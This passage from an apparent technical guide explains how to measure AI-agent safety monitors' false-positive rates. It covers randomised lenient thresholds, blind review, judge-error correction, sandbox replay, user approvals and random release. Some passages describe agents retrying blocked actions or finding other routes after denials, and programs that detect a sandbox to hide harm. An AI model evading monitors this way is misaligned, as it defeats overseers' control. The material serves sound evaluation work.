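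These studies test whether an algorithm would release fewer people who then fail to return to court. They don't report how many jailed defendants would have returned, which is the equivalent of a monitor's false positives.

### Assigning sessions to two thresholds

If a monitor gives each action a risk score, the company can run the comparison as a randomised trial with two groups of sessions, called arms.

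1. Choose two thresholds. The standard monitor might block any action that scores above 0.5, and the lenient one only those above 0.9.
2. Before each session starts, assign it at random to the lenient or the standard arm, and keep it there until it ends.
3. Store the score of every checked action. In the lenient arm, block only at the lenient threshold, but also record what the standard monitor would have blocked.
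4. After the waiting period, find out which of the actions that ran did harm.

If both monitors use the same score, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the strict monitor will block every action the lenient one blocks, because any action that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.5. The company should apply both thresholds to the same stored score, since a language model may give a different score if it checks the action again.

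Some monitors give a verdict or a coarse rating instead of a fine-grained score. In the test by Yang and colleagues, for example, Codex's monitor blocked some medium-risk actions as well as high-risk ones. A more lenient version could block only the high-risk actions, so the medium-risk ones would run and we could see their outcomes.

A lenient version with a different prompt is less reliable, because it might block some actions that the standard monitor would allow. Harm is so rare that even a few such disagreements matter. Suppose the lenient monitor blocked 100 of 50,000 actions and the standard monitor would have allowed 10 of those. The standard monitor might then miss up to 10 harmful actions that the trial never reveals, which is a large number if the trial finds only 25.

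Some products already contain a strict and a lenient monitor. In auto mode, the second stage allows most of the actions that the first stage flags, so a company could use ordinary logs to learn how often those flags were wrong. It wouldn't need to randomise, because both stages judge the same actions. But it would still have no outcomes for the actions that auto mode blocks.

### Why whole sessions

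If the company randomly assigned a threshold to each action, an agent could have an upload blocked under the standard threshold, retry it, and succeed under the lenient one. The retry would appear in the data only because of the earlier block, so the two groups of actions would no longer be comparable. Assigning a threshold to each session instead keeps the agent under the same threshold throughout.

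Users can cause a similar problem by restarting blocked tasks in new sessions. Half of the restarts will land in the lenient arm, which will then contain more suspicious work than it should. The company can prevent this by keeping each user or task in the same arm throughout the trial.

Using whole sessions makes the estimates less precise, however, because one session can contain several similar mistakes. Suppose the trial finds 350 harmless actions that the standard monitor would have blocked. If they are independent, the 95% interval for this count is about 313 to 387. If they came from 70 sessions with five each, the interval widens to about 268 to 432. The company should therefore calculate its intervals from the variation between sessions.

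The standard arm also lets the company check whether blocking changes how agents behave, which it can't do with shadow mode alone. Suppose the standard monitor blocks 620 of 50,000 actions in its own arm but would have blocked only 500 of 50,000 in the lenient arm. If the actions are independent, the difference of 120 is too large to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that agents respond to blocks with further attempts, which the monitor also blocks.

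### From a failure rate to a false-positive rate

The invented company assigns half of its sessions to each arm. Over a month, the lenient monitor blocks 100 of the 50,000 checked actions in its arm. The standard monitor would have blocked 500, including the same 100. After three months, the company knows the following about the lenient arm.

| Actions in the lenient arm | Number | Harmless | Harmful |
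|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors allow | 49,500 | 49,475 | 25 |
| Only the standard monitor would block | 400 | 350 | 50 |
| Both monitors block | 100 | Hidden | Hidden |

Contraction starts with the 49,900 actions that the lenient monitor allowed and removes the 400 riskiest. Of the remaining actions, 25 are harmful, so the standard monitor's estimated failure rate is 25 / 50,000, or 0.05%.

The company could have learned this from the standard arm, where the monitor actually made the decisions. Contraction is most useful for a model that has not yet made any decisions, so here the two figures mainly serve as a check on each other. With about 25 harmful actions expected in each arm, a difference of up to about 14 would be unsurprising. A much larger difference would suggest that the arms received different work or that agents behaved differently in them.

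To get from the failure rate to the false-positive rate, the company needs the 400 actions that contraction removes and then ignores. Of these, 350 were harmless, so the standard monitor would have blocked at least 350 harmless actions. If all 100 actions that both monitors block were also harmless, the total would be 450. With x as the number of wrong blocks, the false-positive rate is

x / (x + 49,475)

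This gives 0.70% for x = 350 and 0.90% for x = 450. The true rate is 0.80%, because 50 of the 100 hidden actions were harmless.

| Measure for the standard monitor | From the log alone | From the trial | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0% to 1.0% | 0.70% to 0.90% | 0.80% |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 0% to 100% | 70% to 90% | 80% |
| Recall | 0% to 95% | 67% to 86% | 80% |

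The trial improves the second and third measures most.

The trial can also rank two monitors more precisely than it can measure either one. Suppose a candidate monitor would block the same 100 actions and 400 others, but would miss only 15 harmful actions instead of 25. Both monitors block 500 actions, so the candidate would block 10 more harmful actions and exactly 10 fewer harmless ones on this traffic. The company doesn't need to know what the 100 hidden actions would have done, because they add the same number of mistakes to both totals.

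### How much harm the trial lets through

In the lenient arm, 50 harmful actions ran that the standard monitor would have stopped. Running the same 50,000 actions in shadow mode would have let 100 such actions through, but every outcome would have been visible, leaving no gap between the lowest and highest possible false-positive rates. The lenient threshold halves the number of these harmful actions but leaves a gap of 0.2 percentage points.

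This gap is roughly as wide as the lenient monitor's block rate, here 100 / 50,000, or 0.2 percentage points. To narrow it to 0.1 points, the company would have to set the threshold so that the lenient monitor blocks only 50 actions. The other 50 would then run, including some of the most dangerous in the trial.

The company can also reduce the harm by putting fewer sessions in the lenient arm. This doesn't widen the gap due to hidden outcomes, but it increases sampling error.

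| Share of sessions in the lenient arm | Additional harmful actions that run | Range from the counts | Range with a 95% allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.70% to 0.90% | 0.54% to 1.09% |
| 50% | 50 | 0.70% to 0.90% | 0.63% to 0.98% |
| 100% | 100 | 0.70% to 0.90% | 0.65% to 0.96% |

The last column assumes that actions are independent, so real ranges would be wider. Raising the lenient arm's share of sessions from 10% to 50% narrows the range considerably, but raising it from 50% to 100% adds little precision and doubles the harm. It would also leave the company with no standard arm to use as a check.

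### Estimating what the lenient monitor hides

The trial provides no information about the 100 actions that even the lenient monitor blocks. The company can report the range, or make an assumption about these actions to get a single estimate. If it followed De-Arteaga and colleagues' rule of treating consistent refusals as correct, it would count all 100 as harmful and get the lowest rate in the range, 0.70%.

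Another approach is to extrapolate to a decision-maker who never refuses. Economists have used it to study bail judges in New York City. They start from an imaginary judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigns cases at random, the share of this judge's released defendants who miss court or reoffend must be close to the share among all defendants. No such judge exists in the data, so they estimate this share by extending the trend among real judges with different release rates.

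Similarly, the company can measure how the share of harmful actions rises with the monitor's score and extend the trend to the 100 hidden actions. Suppose it sorts the 400 visible actions by score and finds that 15 of the 200 lower-scoring actions were harmful (7.5%), compared with 35 of the 200 higher-scoring ones (17.5%). The estimate for the hidden actions depends on the shape of the curve the company chooses to extend this trend.

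| Assumption about the 100 hidden actions | Harmful among the 100 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as the 400 on average | 12.5 | 0.88% |
| Danger keeps rising in a straight line | 25 | 0.85% |
| Danger keeps rising by the same ratio | 33 | 0.84% |
| True number (unknown to the company) | 50 | 0.80% |

All three assumptions lead to an overestimate of the false-positive rate because danger rises more steeply near the top of the scale than further down. The company could just as easily have underestimated the rate if the highest scores had gone to actions that look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting an empty folder called "production".

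Extrapolation is risky even though the lenient monitor allows 99.8% of actions, because the 0.2% it blocks contain 50 of the 125 harmful actions in the arm. When harm is rare and the monitor is good at finding it, even a very lenient monitor can prevent a large part of the harm from being observed.

### Inferring hidden risk from a refusal

The causal model that Mathioudakis describes treats a judge's refusal to release a defendant as evidence about risk factors missing from the file. If the file suggests low risk but the judge jails the defendant anyway, the judge probably saw something worrying that wasn't recorded, so the defendant is more likely to fail if released than the file alone would suggest. If the file already suggests high risk, the refusal is much weaker evidence of unrecorded factors.

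The method turns this reasoning into two equations, one for the chance that a particular judge releases the defendant and one for the chance of a good outcome after release. Both depend on the recorded risk and on a hidden risk, and each judge has their own level of leniency. A computer draws many sets of values that fit the observed decisions and outcomes, uses each set to fill in the missing outcomes, and averages the resulting failure rates. Mathioudakis reports that the estimates are more accurate and have lower variance than those from earlier methods, because the method uses every judge's cases.

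The method works only if the hidden factor that makes a judge more likely to jail someone also makes that person more likely to fail. A monitor's unrecorded reasons for blocking would likewise have to be, on the whole, signs of real harm. That is doubtful if the monitor often blocks harmless uploads because it doesn't recognise the destination.

The simulations also gave the method an advantage, because their designers generated the data from equations much like the model's. The test with real defendants is better evidence, although its judges were simulated too.

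The method is less useful if the company has stored the monitor's scores. The score and the threshold fully determine whether an action is blocked, so knowing that it was blocked adds no information about hidden risk beyond the score itself. The model can then only extrapolate from visible scores to higher ones, as in the table above. The method could be more useful for old logs that contain verdicts but no scores, provided they come from several monitors that differ in strictness.

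### Using the assignment as an instrument

Economists would call the random choice of arm an instrument. To qualify, the choice must affect the decisions, be unrelated to how dangerous the cases are, and affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. Chen and colleagues regard contraction as a heuristic and use the instrument framework to work out what we can and can't learn from several decision-makers.

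Under these conditions, the company can compare the two arms even if it never recorded the standard monitor's verdicts in the lenient arm. Harmful actions that ran made up 0.15% of checked actions in the lenient arm (75 of 50,000) and 0.05% in the standard arm (25 of 50,000). The lenient monitor allowed 99.8% of actions and the standard one 99.0%. Dividing the first difference by the second gives

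(0.15 − 0.05) / (99.8 − 99.0) = 12.5%

This is the harm rate among the actions on which the two monitors differ, and it matches the table's 50 harmful actions out of 400. Comparing the arms is less precise than counting directly. Allowing for chance, the comparison gives about 30 to 70 harmful actions, while the direct count gives about 36 to 64.

Chen and colleagues apply the same calculation to cases with the same recorded features. They show that it gives the harm rate for all such cases if, in addition, the cases on which decision-makers differ are as dangerous, on average, as the rest. They consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong. The condition fails for the two monitors, for example, because they differ only on suspicious actions, which are more dangerous than average. If the company took 12.5% as the harm rate for all its actions, its estimate would be fifty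 times the true rate of 0.25%.

When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues instead derive the tightest possible range. A simple version works for the invented company. The lenient arm contains 75 known harmful actions and 100 with unknown outcomes, so between 75 and 175 of its actions were harmful. Because assignment was random, the standard arm should contain about the same number. 25 harmful actions ran in that arm, so between 50 and 150 of its 500 blocked actions were harmful, and between 350 and 450 blocks were wrong. The false-positive rate is again between 0.70% and 0.90%.

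### Why earlier versions of the monitor are not a lenient arm

Many companies will already have logs from an older, more lenient version of their monitor. They can run the new version on those logs and count the harmless actions that it would have blocked. But this count describes the old traffic, which the new traffic may not resemble.

Suppose the company used a lenient version of the monitor in March, when its agents had no access to production systems, and introduced the standard version in April along with that access. Of 100,000 actions in March, the lenient version blocked 50, and the standard version would have blocked those and 300 more. If 290 of the 300 were harmless, the standard version's false-positive rate on the March traffic was between 0.29% and 0.34%. Its true rate in April is 0.80%, because the agents now take many harmless actions that look dangerous, and the company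 couldn't have learned this from a larger March log.

The choice of monitor can also change the traffic. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a formal model in which the cases that arrive depend on the decision rule in use. Data collected under one rule therefore come from a different population than the next rule will face, and they also lack the outcomes of refused cases. Users of AI agents may stop requesting tasks that the monitor tends to block, or split them into smaller steps. Agents that receive a reason for each block may choose different commands for the rest of the session.

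A new version may also differ in more than strictness. If developers fix a fault that made the old monitor block harmless package installations, the new monitor will allow some actions that the old one stopped. The log contains no outcomes for these actions, so contraction's agreement assumption fails.

Letting teams choose their own threshold creates similar problems within a single month. A team that handles customer data may choose the strict setting and a team that builds prototypes the lenient one, so a difference in their results could reflect their work as well as the threshold. If the company introduces a new version gradually, it can avoid this by choosing at random which teams switch first. Until the last team has switched, the old and new versions run side by side on comparable work. With only a few teams, though, chance differences between them could still be large, so randomising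 sessions gives a better comparison where the software allows it.

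## Judging blocked actions without running them

Shadow mode and a lenient threshold reveal outcomes by letting some harmful actions run. A company that can't accept this can instead have people read a sample of blocked actions and judge what each would have done, or run the actions in an isolated copy of its systems. Neither method does any damage, but both can be wrong, so the company also has to measure their error rates.

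### How to run a blind review

The invented company could review 200 of its 1,000 blocks as follows.

1. Draw 200 blocked actions at random from the month's log.
2. Mix in 200 allowed actions that look similar, such as uploads to unlisted sites.
3. End each record just before the action, so that reviewers see neither the monitor's verdict nor what happened next.
4. Give reviewers everything the monitor read, plus facts it lacked, such as the contents of the affected files, who can read the destination, and whether a backup exists.
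5. Have two people label each action separately, using the company's written definition of harm.
6. Record how often they disagree, then ask a third person to settle those cases without changing the original labels.

At five minutes per action, the two reviewers would need about 67 hours in total.

The allowed actions hide the monitor's verdicts from reviewers only if they resemble the blocked ones. A random sample of allowed actions would be mostly routine commands, so reviewers could guess that the monitor had blocked any action that looked alarming.

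*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) had an expert label 60 records without seeing the language model's decisions, to avoid anchoring the expert to them. By contrast, in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of which agent actions are reversible, the reviewer rated 148 tools, but for 139 of them he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so the study does not claim independent agreement.

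The extra context lets reviewers catch mistakes that the monitor couldn't avoid. For example, auto mode's monitor might block an agent from cancelling a job because it wasn't shown that the agent had correctly looked the job up. A reviewer who sees the lookup can recognise the mistake, but one who has only the monitor's evidence is likely to repeat it.

Some disagreement among annotators is normal. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle risk, annotators labelled agents' thoughts and actions without seeing a model's labels. They were unanimous on 165 of 243 items, reached a majority on 67 and tied on 11.

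High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of harmless actions and 15% of harmful ones would agree on about 80% of the company's blocks if their mistakes were independent, and on more if they tended to make the same mistakes. Even two people who each called a random 75% of the blocks harmless would agree on 62.5% of them, so the company should also report a measure that allows for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the two reviewers with independent mistakes would score about 0.48.

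The company also shouldn't recheck only the labels that contradict the monitor. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that, during its own validation, an annotator re-examined the 13 outputs on which they had disagreed with an automated classifier and changed 10 labels, all towards the classifier. The agreement score rose from 0.713 to 0.936, but rechecking only disagreements could not have lowered it. If the invented company rechecked only the blocks that its reviewers had called harmless, the share of blocks labelled harmless would fall from 75% to about 65%, further from the true 80%.

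Hiding the earlier labels from reviewers makes a recheck more credible. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled 84 responses on which an automated evaluator and a person had disagreed. They changed 18 of the 84 human labels. But even a blind recheck of disagreements can't find the cases where the evaluator and the person made the same mistake.

### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

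Suppose the reviewers call 150 of the 200 sampled blocks harmless, or 75%. From other evidence, the company knows that they pass 90% of truly harmless actions and 15% of harmful ones. If h is the true share of harmless actions among the blocks, the reviewers should pass this share:

0.90h + 0.15(1 − h)

Setting this equal to 0.75 and solving for h gives

h = (0.75 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 80%

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here it gives 800 wrong blocks and a false-positive rate of 800 / 99,750, or 0.80%, which is the true rate. Without the correction, the company would have estimated 750 wrong blocks and a rate of 0.75%.

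*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected share of wrong blocks. The interval accounts for random variation in both the reviewed sample and the calibration set, which is the set of cases with known answers that the company used to measure its reviewers' accuracy. With 100 harmless and 100 harmful calibration cases, the 95% interval for this share is about 70% to 91%, which puts the false-positive rate between 0.70% and 0.91%. That range is narrower than the 0.63% to 0.98% from the trial with half of the sessions under a lenient threshold, and no harmful action had to run. But the interval is only right if the reviewers make mistakes as often on the blocked actions as on the calibration cases.

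Reviewing all 1,000 blocks would narrow the interval for the share only from about ±11 percentage points to about ±8, because the reviewers' error rates would still be uncertain. The company can also divide its calibration cases more efficiently. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, it would use about 140 harmless and 60 harmful cases, because most blocks are harmless and the 90% therefore affects the result more than the 15%.

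### Where the error rates come from

The best calibration cases are flagged actions that ran anyway. A month in shadow mode would give the company 800 harmless and 200 harmful cases. A trial with a lenient threshold would give it 350 harmless and 50 harmful cases, but would leave out the highest-scoring actions.

A company with neither can use allowed actions with known outcomes, or test cases it wrote itself. Both are usually easier to judge than blocked actions. The monitor allowed most harmless actions because nothing about them looked suspicious, and people who write test cases tend to make the danger obvious.

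Medical researchers call the resulting problem the spectrum effect. A test's accuracy varies with the group of people who take it, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, using 856 blood samples from residents of a German county. They checked several antibody tests against a laboratory measure of how well each sample neutralised the virus. Leaving out the 241 samples with intermediate values raised the share of positive samples detected from 85.3% to 95.9% for one test and from 89.2% to 98.2% for another.

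The same thing can happen to the company's reviewers. In each row below, they pass 75% of the sampled blocks, but the company has measured their error rates on different cases.

| Calibration cases | Harmless actions passed | Harmful actions passed | Corrected share of wrong blocks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as the blocked actions | 90% | 15% | 80% | 0.80% |
| Harmless cases too easy | 98% | 15% | 72% | 0.73% |
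| Harmful cases too easy | 90% | 5% | 82% | 0.83% |
| Both too easy | 98% | 5% | 75% | 0.75% |

The correction leaves the original 75% almost unchanged when both kinds of case are too easy, and it makes the estimate worse when only the harmless cases are too easy.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even if the calibration cases and the blocked actions contain different mixes of harmless and harmful actions, provided the reviewer's error rates are the same on both.

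The correction becomes unreliable when reviewers can barely tell harmless actions from harmful ones, because it divides by the difference between the rates at which they pass each kind. That difference is 0.75 for the company's reviewers. If they passed 60% of harmless actions and 40% of harmful ones, it would be 0.20, and dividing by it would multiply any error in the measured share by five.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how assuming that a judge has the same error rates on two models can mislead a comparison. One language model judged biology answers from two other models. The difference between its pass rates for right and wrong answers was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one comparison that applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected result favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. A company that compares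 two monitors should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates separately on each monitor's blocks.

### When a language model can be the reviewer

A language model could review all 1,000 blocks in minutes, but the company would first need reliable human labels to measure the model's error rates. It might do better to estimate the false-positive rate directly from those labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. For every model, the estimate corrected for the model's errors was less precise than one from the same number of human labels alone. In the invented deployment, a model with pass rates of 90% and 15% would also give a slightly less precise estimate than the human labels alone. The model becomes worthwhile if its error rates stay stable, because the company can reuse one set of human labels for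 many months.

A poor reviewer can make the correction useless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that judged a company's transaction agents with a recall of about 0.2. On one set of conversations the model reported no defects, and no formula can recover the true rate from a reviewer that never flags anything.

The reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Using a different kind of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made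 by Jev, one of the decision models Beno tested.

The estimate can be far off if the model and the monitor make the same mistakes. For example, a model might pass 90% of harmless actions in general but only half of the harmless actions that the monitor blocked, because both tend to flag unfamiliar web addresses. It would then pass 43% of the company's blocks. If the company corrected this figure using the usual pass rates of 90% for harmless actions and 15% for harmful ones, it would conclude that 37% of its blocks were wrong and that the false-positive rate was 0.38%, less than half the true rate.

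The company can't easily check for shared errors. Measuring them usually requires true labels, which deployments lack, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. The human labels in the calibration set can reveal shared errors, but only if they cover actions that the monitor flagged.

Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more than choosing a different model. Wu and colleagues had one model predict each command's effects from its text and the files it mentioned. These predictions didn't reduce the share of safe twins that the approver blocked, but a report of the command's real effects nearly eliminated these blocks. With such a report, even a weaker model blocked 4.9% of the safe twins instead of 53.9%, although it didn't prevent more harm.

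### What a user's approval shows

Companies already have many human judgements on file, because users approve or reject actions whenever the software asks. But a user's approval may not be enough to count an action as harmless.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but, according to Anthropic, reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do reject proposals when they read closely.

Anthropic also measured how often people notice dangerous commands. It recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

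| Outcome for the planted command | Number of testers' sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tester stopped it | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode blocked the same command | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |
| Auto mode blocked it but the tester approved it | 800 | 76% |
| The tester stopped it but auto mode allowed it | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

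These figures make approval weak evidence that an action was harmless. If users approve 97% of harmless actions and 86.4% of harmful ones, an approval raises the chance that one of the company's blocked actions was harmless from 80% to only about 82%. If the company treated approvals as labels, it would conclude that 95% of its blocks were wrong. The correction formula could in theory fix this, but it would divide by about 0.11, so an error of one percentage point in the approval rate would become about nine points in the result. Both inputs are also rough, because the 97% covers prompts of every kind and the 86.4% comes from testers who weren't protecting their own projects.

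People may be more careful when they understand what they are asked to approve. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The software described each action in plain language. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested actions and 94.1% of the necessary ones.

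Their approvals depended heavily on the action. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21%. Some people may have welcomed the call. Yan therefore treats what the task requires and what the user would like as separate standards. An approval may show that the user wanted the action, which matters under the authorisation definition, but it doesn't show that the action was harmless.

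### Overrides and appeals

After a block, some users override the monitor or ask an administrator to reverse the decision. They do so only if they notice the block, care about the action and believe it was safe. A user whose agent ran overnight may never learn of the block. Users also won't complain if the agent found another way to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues say this happens after more than half of denials inside OpenAI.

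The success rate of appeals is therefore a poor estimate of the share of blocks that are wrong. If users appealed 84 of the invented company's 1,000 blocks and won 80 of those appeals, using the success rate would give an estimate that 95% of all blocks were wrong.

Like harmless retries, successful appeals can still give a minimum for the number of wrong blocks. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) applies this reasoning to social media platforms that remove posts. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform admits was wrong, so the number of wrong removals is at least the number of successful appeals, regardless of who chose to appeal. In the paper's example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals, and has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It has broken that promise unless more than 36.2%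 of the reversals were mistakes.

By the same calculation, the invented company's 80 successful appeals mean that at least 8% of its blocks were wrong. If it had promised that at most 5% would be wrong, it would have missed the target unless more than 37.5% of the successful appeals were mistakes. The company could estimate that share by having reviewers judge a sample of the successful appeals again without knowing the original result. However, the 80 wrong blocks show only that the false-positive rate is at least 0.08%, and the true rate is ten times that.

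The minimum holds only if each appeal concerns the original decision. Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals that rest on new evidence or a more generous standard, and they require every reversal to belong to a removal in the group under study. The exclusion of new evidence matters for Codex, because its monitor sees the user's approval when it reviews a denied action again. If it then allows the action, the first denial may still have been right under the authorisation definition, because the user hadn't yet approved.

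Some researchers also use reversals to learn about other cases. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding*, Kiani, Barton and colleagues (2023) study children whom the authorities removed from their homes and returned within 30 days. They assume these removals were mistakes, since the families had little time to change. Their method also needs decision-makers who differ in strictness, so that children like those wrongly removed in one place stay at home in another. A company with a single monitor can't make this comparison.

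### Safer second attempts

An agent's success with a safer second attempt doesn't show that the block was right. In one of Wu and colleagues' test cases, a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a tool, but the tool also overwrites a source file. After a block, the agent copies the project files to the right folder itself and finishes safely. If the tool had been harmless and the block a mistake, the agent could have done the same thing, and the log would look the same.

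A second attempt is more informative if it has the same effect as the first. If the monitor blocks an upload and then allows the agent to send the same file to the same place with a different command, one of the verdicts must be wrong. These pairs are worth sending to the reviewers, but the log alone doesn't show which verdict was wrong.

### Replaying blocked actions in a copy

Reviewers who read a command have to predict its effects. The company can avoid some of this guesswork by running the command where it can do no damage. *Lumen-bench* (2026) uses such runs to check a language model's labels against what stored actions do. For example, a command to filter job candidates by a field that no record contains might look harmful, but it would change nothing.

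Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs every shell command this way before deciding whether to allow it. The steps are as follows.

1. Save a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, and disconnect it from the network.
2. Run the command and record the files it reads and changes, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts.
3. Condense the record into a short report for a language model. The typical report takes 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw record.
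4. Keep the new state if the model allows the command, or restore the snapshot if it blocks it.

The approval decision typically takes about three seconds, and the sandbox adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. A company that only wants to estimate its false-positive rate could let the monitor decide as usual, save a snapshot at each block, and replay the blocked actions later. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that can save an agent's files and running programs between any two actions.

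An action that depends on an outside service needs a stand-in for that service. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, provides local versions of web, mail and business services inside its isolated environment. The stand-ins need to record what they receive. In one of Caper's replays, a script that was supposed to check a project's software packages read a file of passwords and tried to contact three outside addresses. The connections failed because the network was off, but the attempts were enough to show that the script was dangerous.

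A dry run takes fewer resources. Many programs have an option that lists the files they would delete or copy without touching them. But the list covers only what the program was written to report, and a project's own scripts often have no such option.

The company can also have a language model simulate a tool's response. *Gecko* (2026) lets agents test a plan on simulated tools before carrying it out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) simulated tools for coding agents inside OpenAI. The simulator had a copy of the code from the right date, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to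 chance, when it had all of them.

A simulator's response can be convincing but wrong about harm, because the simulator doesn't run the code that the command calls. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 31.2% for safety tests in which a language model simulates the tools. Wu and colleagues' predicted effects failed on the safe twins for the same reason. If the company can run the real program in a copy of the system, it should do that instead of simulating it.

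### Testing the copy on known outcomes

The company can test its copy by replaying allowed actions whose real outcomes it knows. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tests simulated office tools in a similar way, using 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. The test needs failures because a copy in which every action succeeds would otherwise pass. Each replay must start from the state that existed before the original action, or it may fail only because a file or user account is missing.

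Even a faithful replay won't match the original exactly. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) removes timestamps and temporary identifiers before comparing the results of repeated runs, so that only meaningful differences remain.

The invented company could replay the 50 harmful actions that its monitor allowed, along with 500 harmless ones that resemble the blocks. Suppose the copy shows harm for 40 of the 50, and also for 5 of the 500. It then passes 99% of harmless actions and 20% of harmful ones, and the company can correct its results just as it did for the reviewers. If the company replayed all 1,000 blocked actions, the copy would show no harm in about 832 of them. The corrected share is

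(0.832 − 0.20) / (0.99 − 0.20) = 80%

With only 50 harmful actions, the 20% has a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%, which would put the false-positive rate between 0.76% and 0.82%. The result also assumes that the copy reveals harm as often among blocked actions as among those the monitor missed. If the monitor missed actions because their harm was well hidden, the copy may reveal harm more often among the blocked ones.

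The company should count failed replays separately. If a command stops because a stand-in service rejects its password, the copy shows no harm, but the real command might have gone on to delete a database. Counting such failures as harmless would inflate the estimated false-positive rate. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that, for similar risks, tests in more realistic environments find more unsafe behaviour, which is consistent with failed replays hiding harm.

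Small differences between a copy and the real system can cause large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT responses from a new model, but the real figure was 35.2. They then ran the released model in their simulation, compared it with the same model in production, and found that most of the 21-fold error came from differences between the two environments.

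### Harms that a copy can't show

Replaying a blocked action in a copy shows only what happens inside that copy. For a blocked upload, the replay can show which file would have gone to which address, but reviewers still have to judge whether sending it would have been harmful. In the invented deployment, reviewers could use a copy to settle most of the 300 deletions and 200 routine commands, but they would still have to rely largely on their own judgement for the 500 uploads.

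Running a blocked action in a copy of the system also misses harms that would come later. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to grant read-only access to billing data and tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In a copy, the role would appear and nothing else would happen, because the damage would come only if someone later misused it. A command that schedules a deletion for next month would look equally harmless unless the reviewer read the schedule.

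Wu and colleagues also warn that a malicious program may detect that it is running in a copy and avoid doing harm there, or that an attacker may spread the damage across several commands that each look harmless. Replaying one blocked command at a time wouldn't reveal an attack spread out in this way.

A replay can show that a command deletes a folder, but whether the loss would take more than an hour to repair depends on what else the company has stored. Before labelling the deletion, a reviewer has to look for a backup outside the copy used for the replay and check that it worked on the day of the block.

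## Letting a random sample of blocked actions run

Reviewers and replays can only predict what a blocked action would have done. To observe the outcome, the company has to let some blocked actions run. If it chooses them at random, it can use their outcomes to estimate those of the rest. In this method, random release, the monitor still checks every action, but each one it would block has a small, known chance of running anyway, called its release probability.

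### How Stripe counted its mistakes

Stripe processes payments for online shops, and its fraud system, Radar, gives every payment a risk score. When Radar allows a fraudulent payment, the cardholder disputes the charge, though this can take two months. When Radar blocks a payment, there is no charge to dispute, so Stripe can't tell from disputes whether the block was right. Michael Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe found out by letting through a random sample of the payments it would have blocked.

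Blocking had also damaged the training data for later models. In Manapat's account, Stripe trains a model, uses it to block payments for a year, and then trains a second one with the same features and algorithm. The second model performs much worse. Manapat blames the first model's blocks, which removed much of the fraud from the data, and argues that new tactics by fraudsters can't explain so large a drop. Senthil Nathan warned in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk on the same system, that models trained only on allowed payments would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had stopped.

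Stripe first released 5% of the payments it would have blocked, choosing each with the same probability. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000,000 payments, assuming Radar blocks any that score above 50.

| Risk score | Payments | Outcomes seen | Legitimate among those seen | Fraudulent among those seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
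| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

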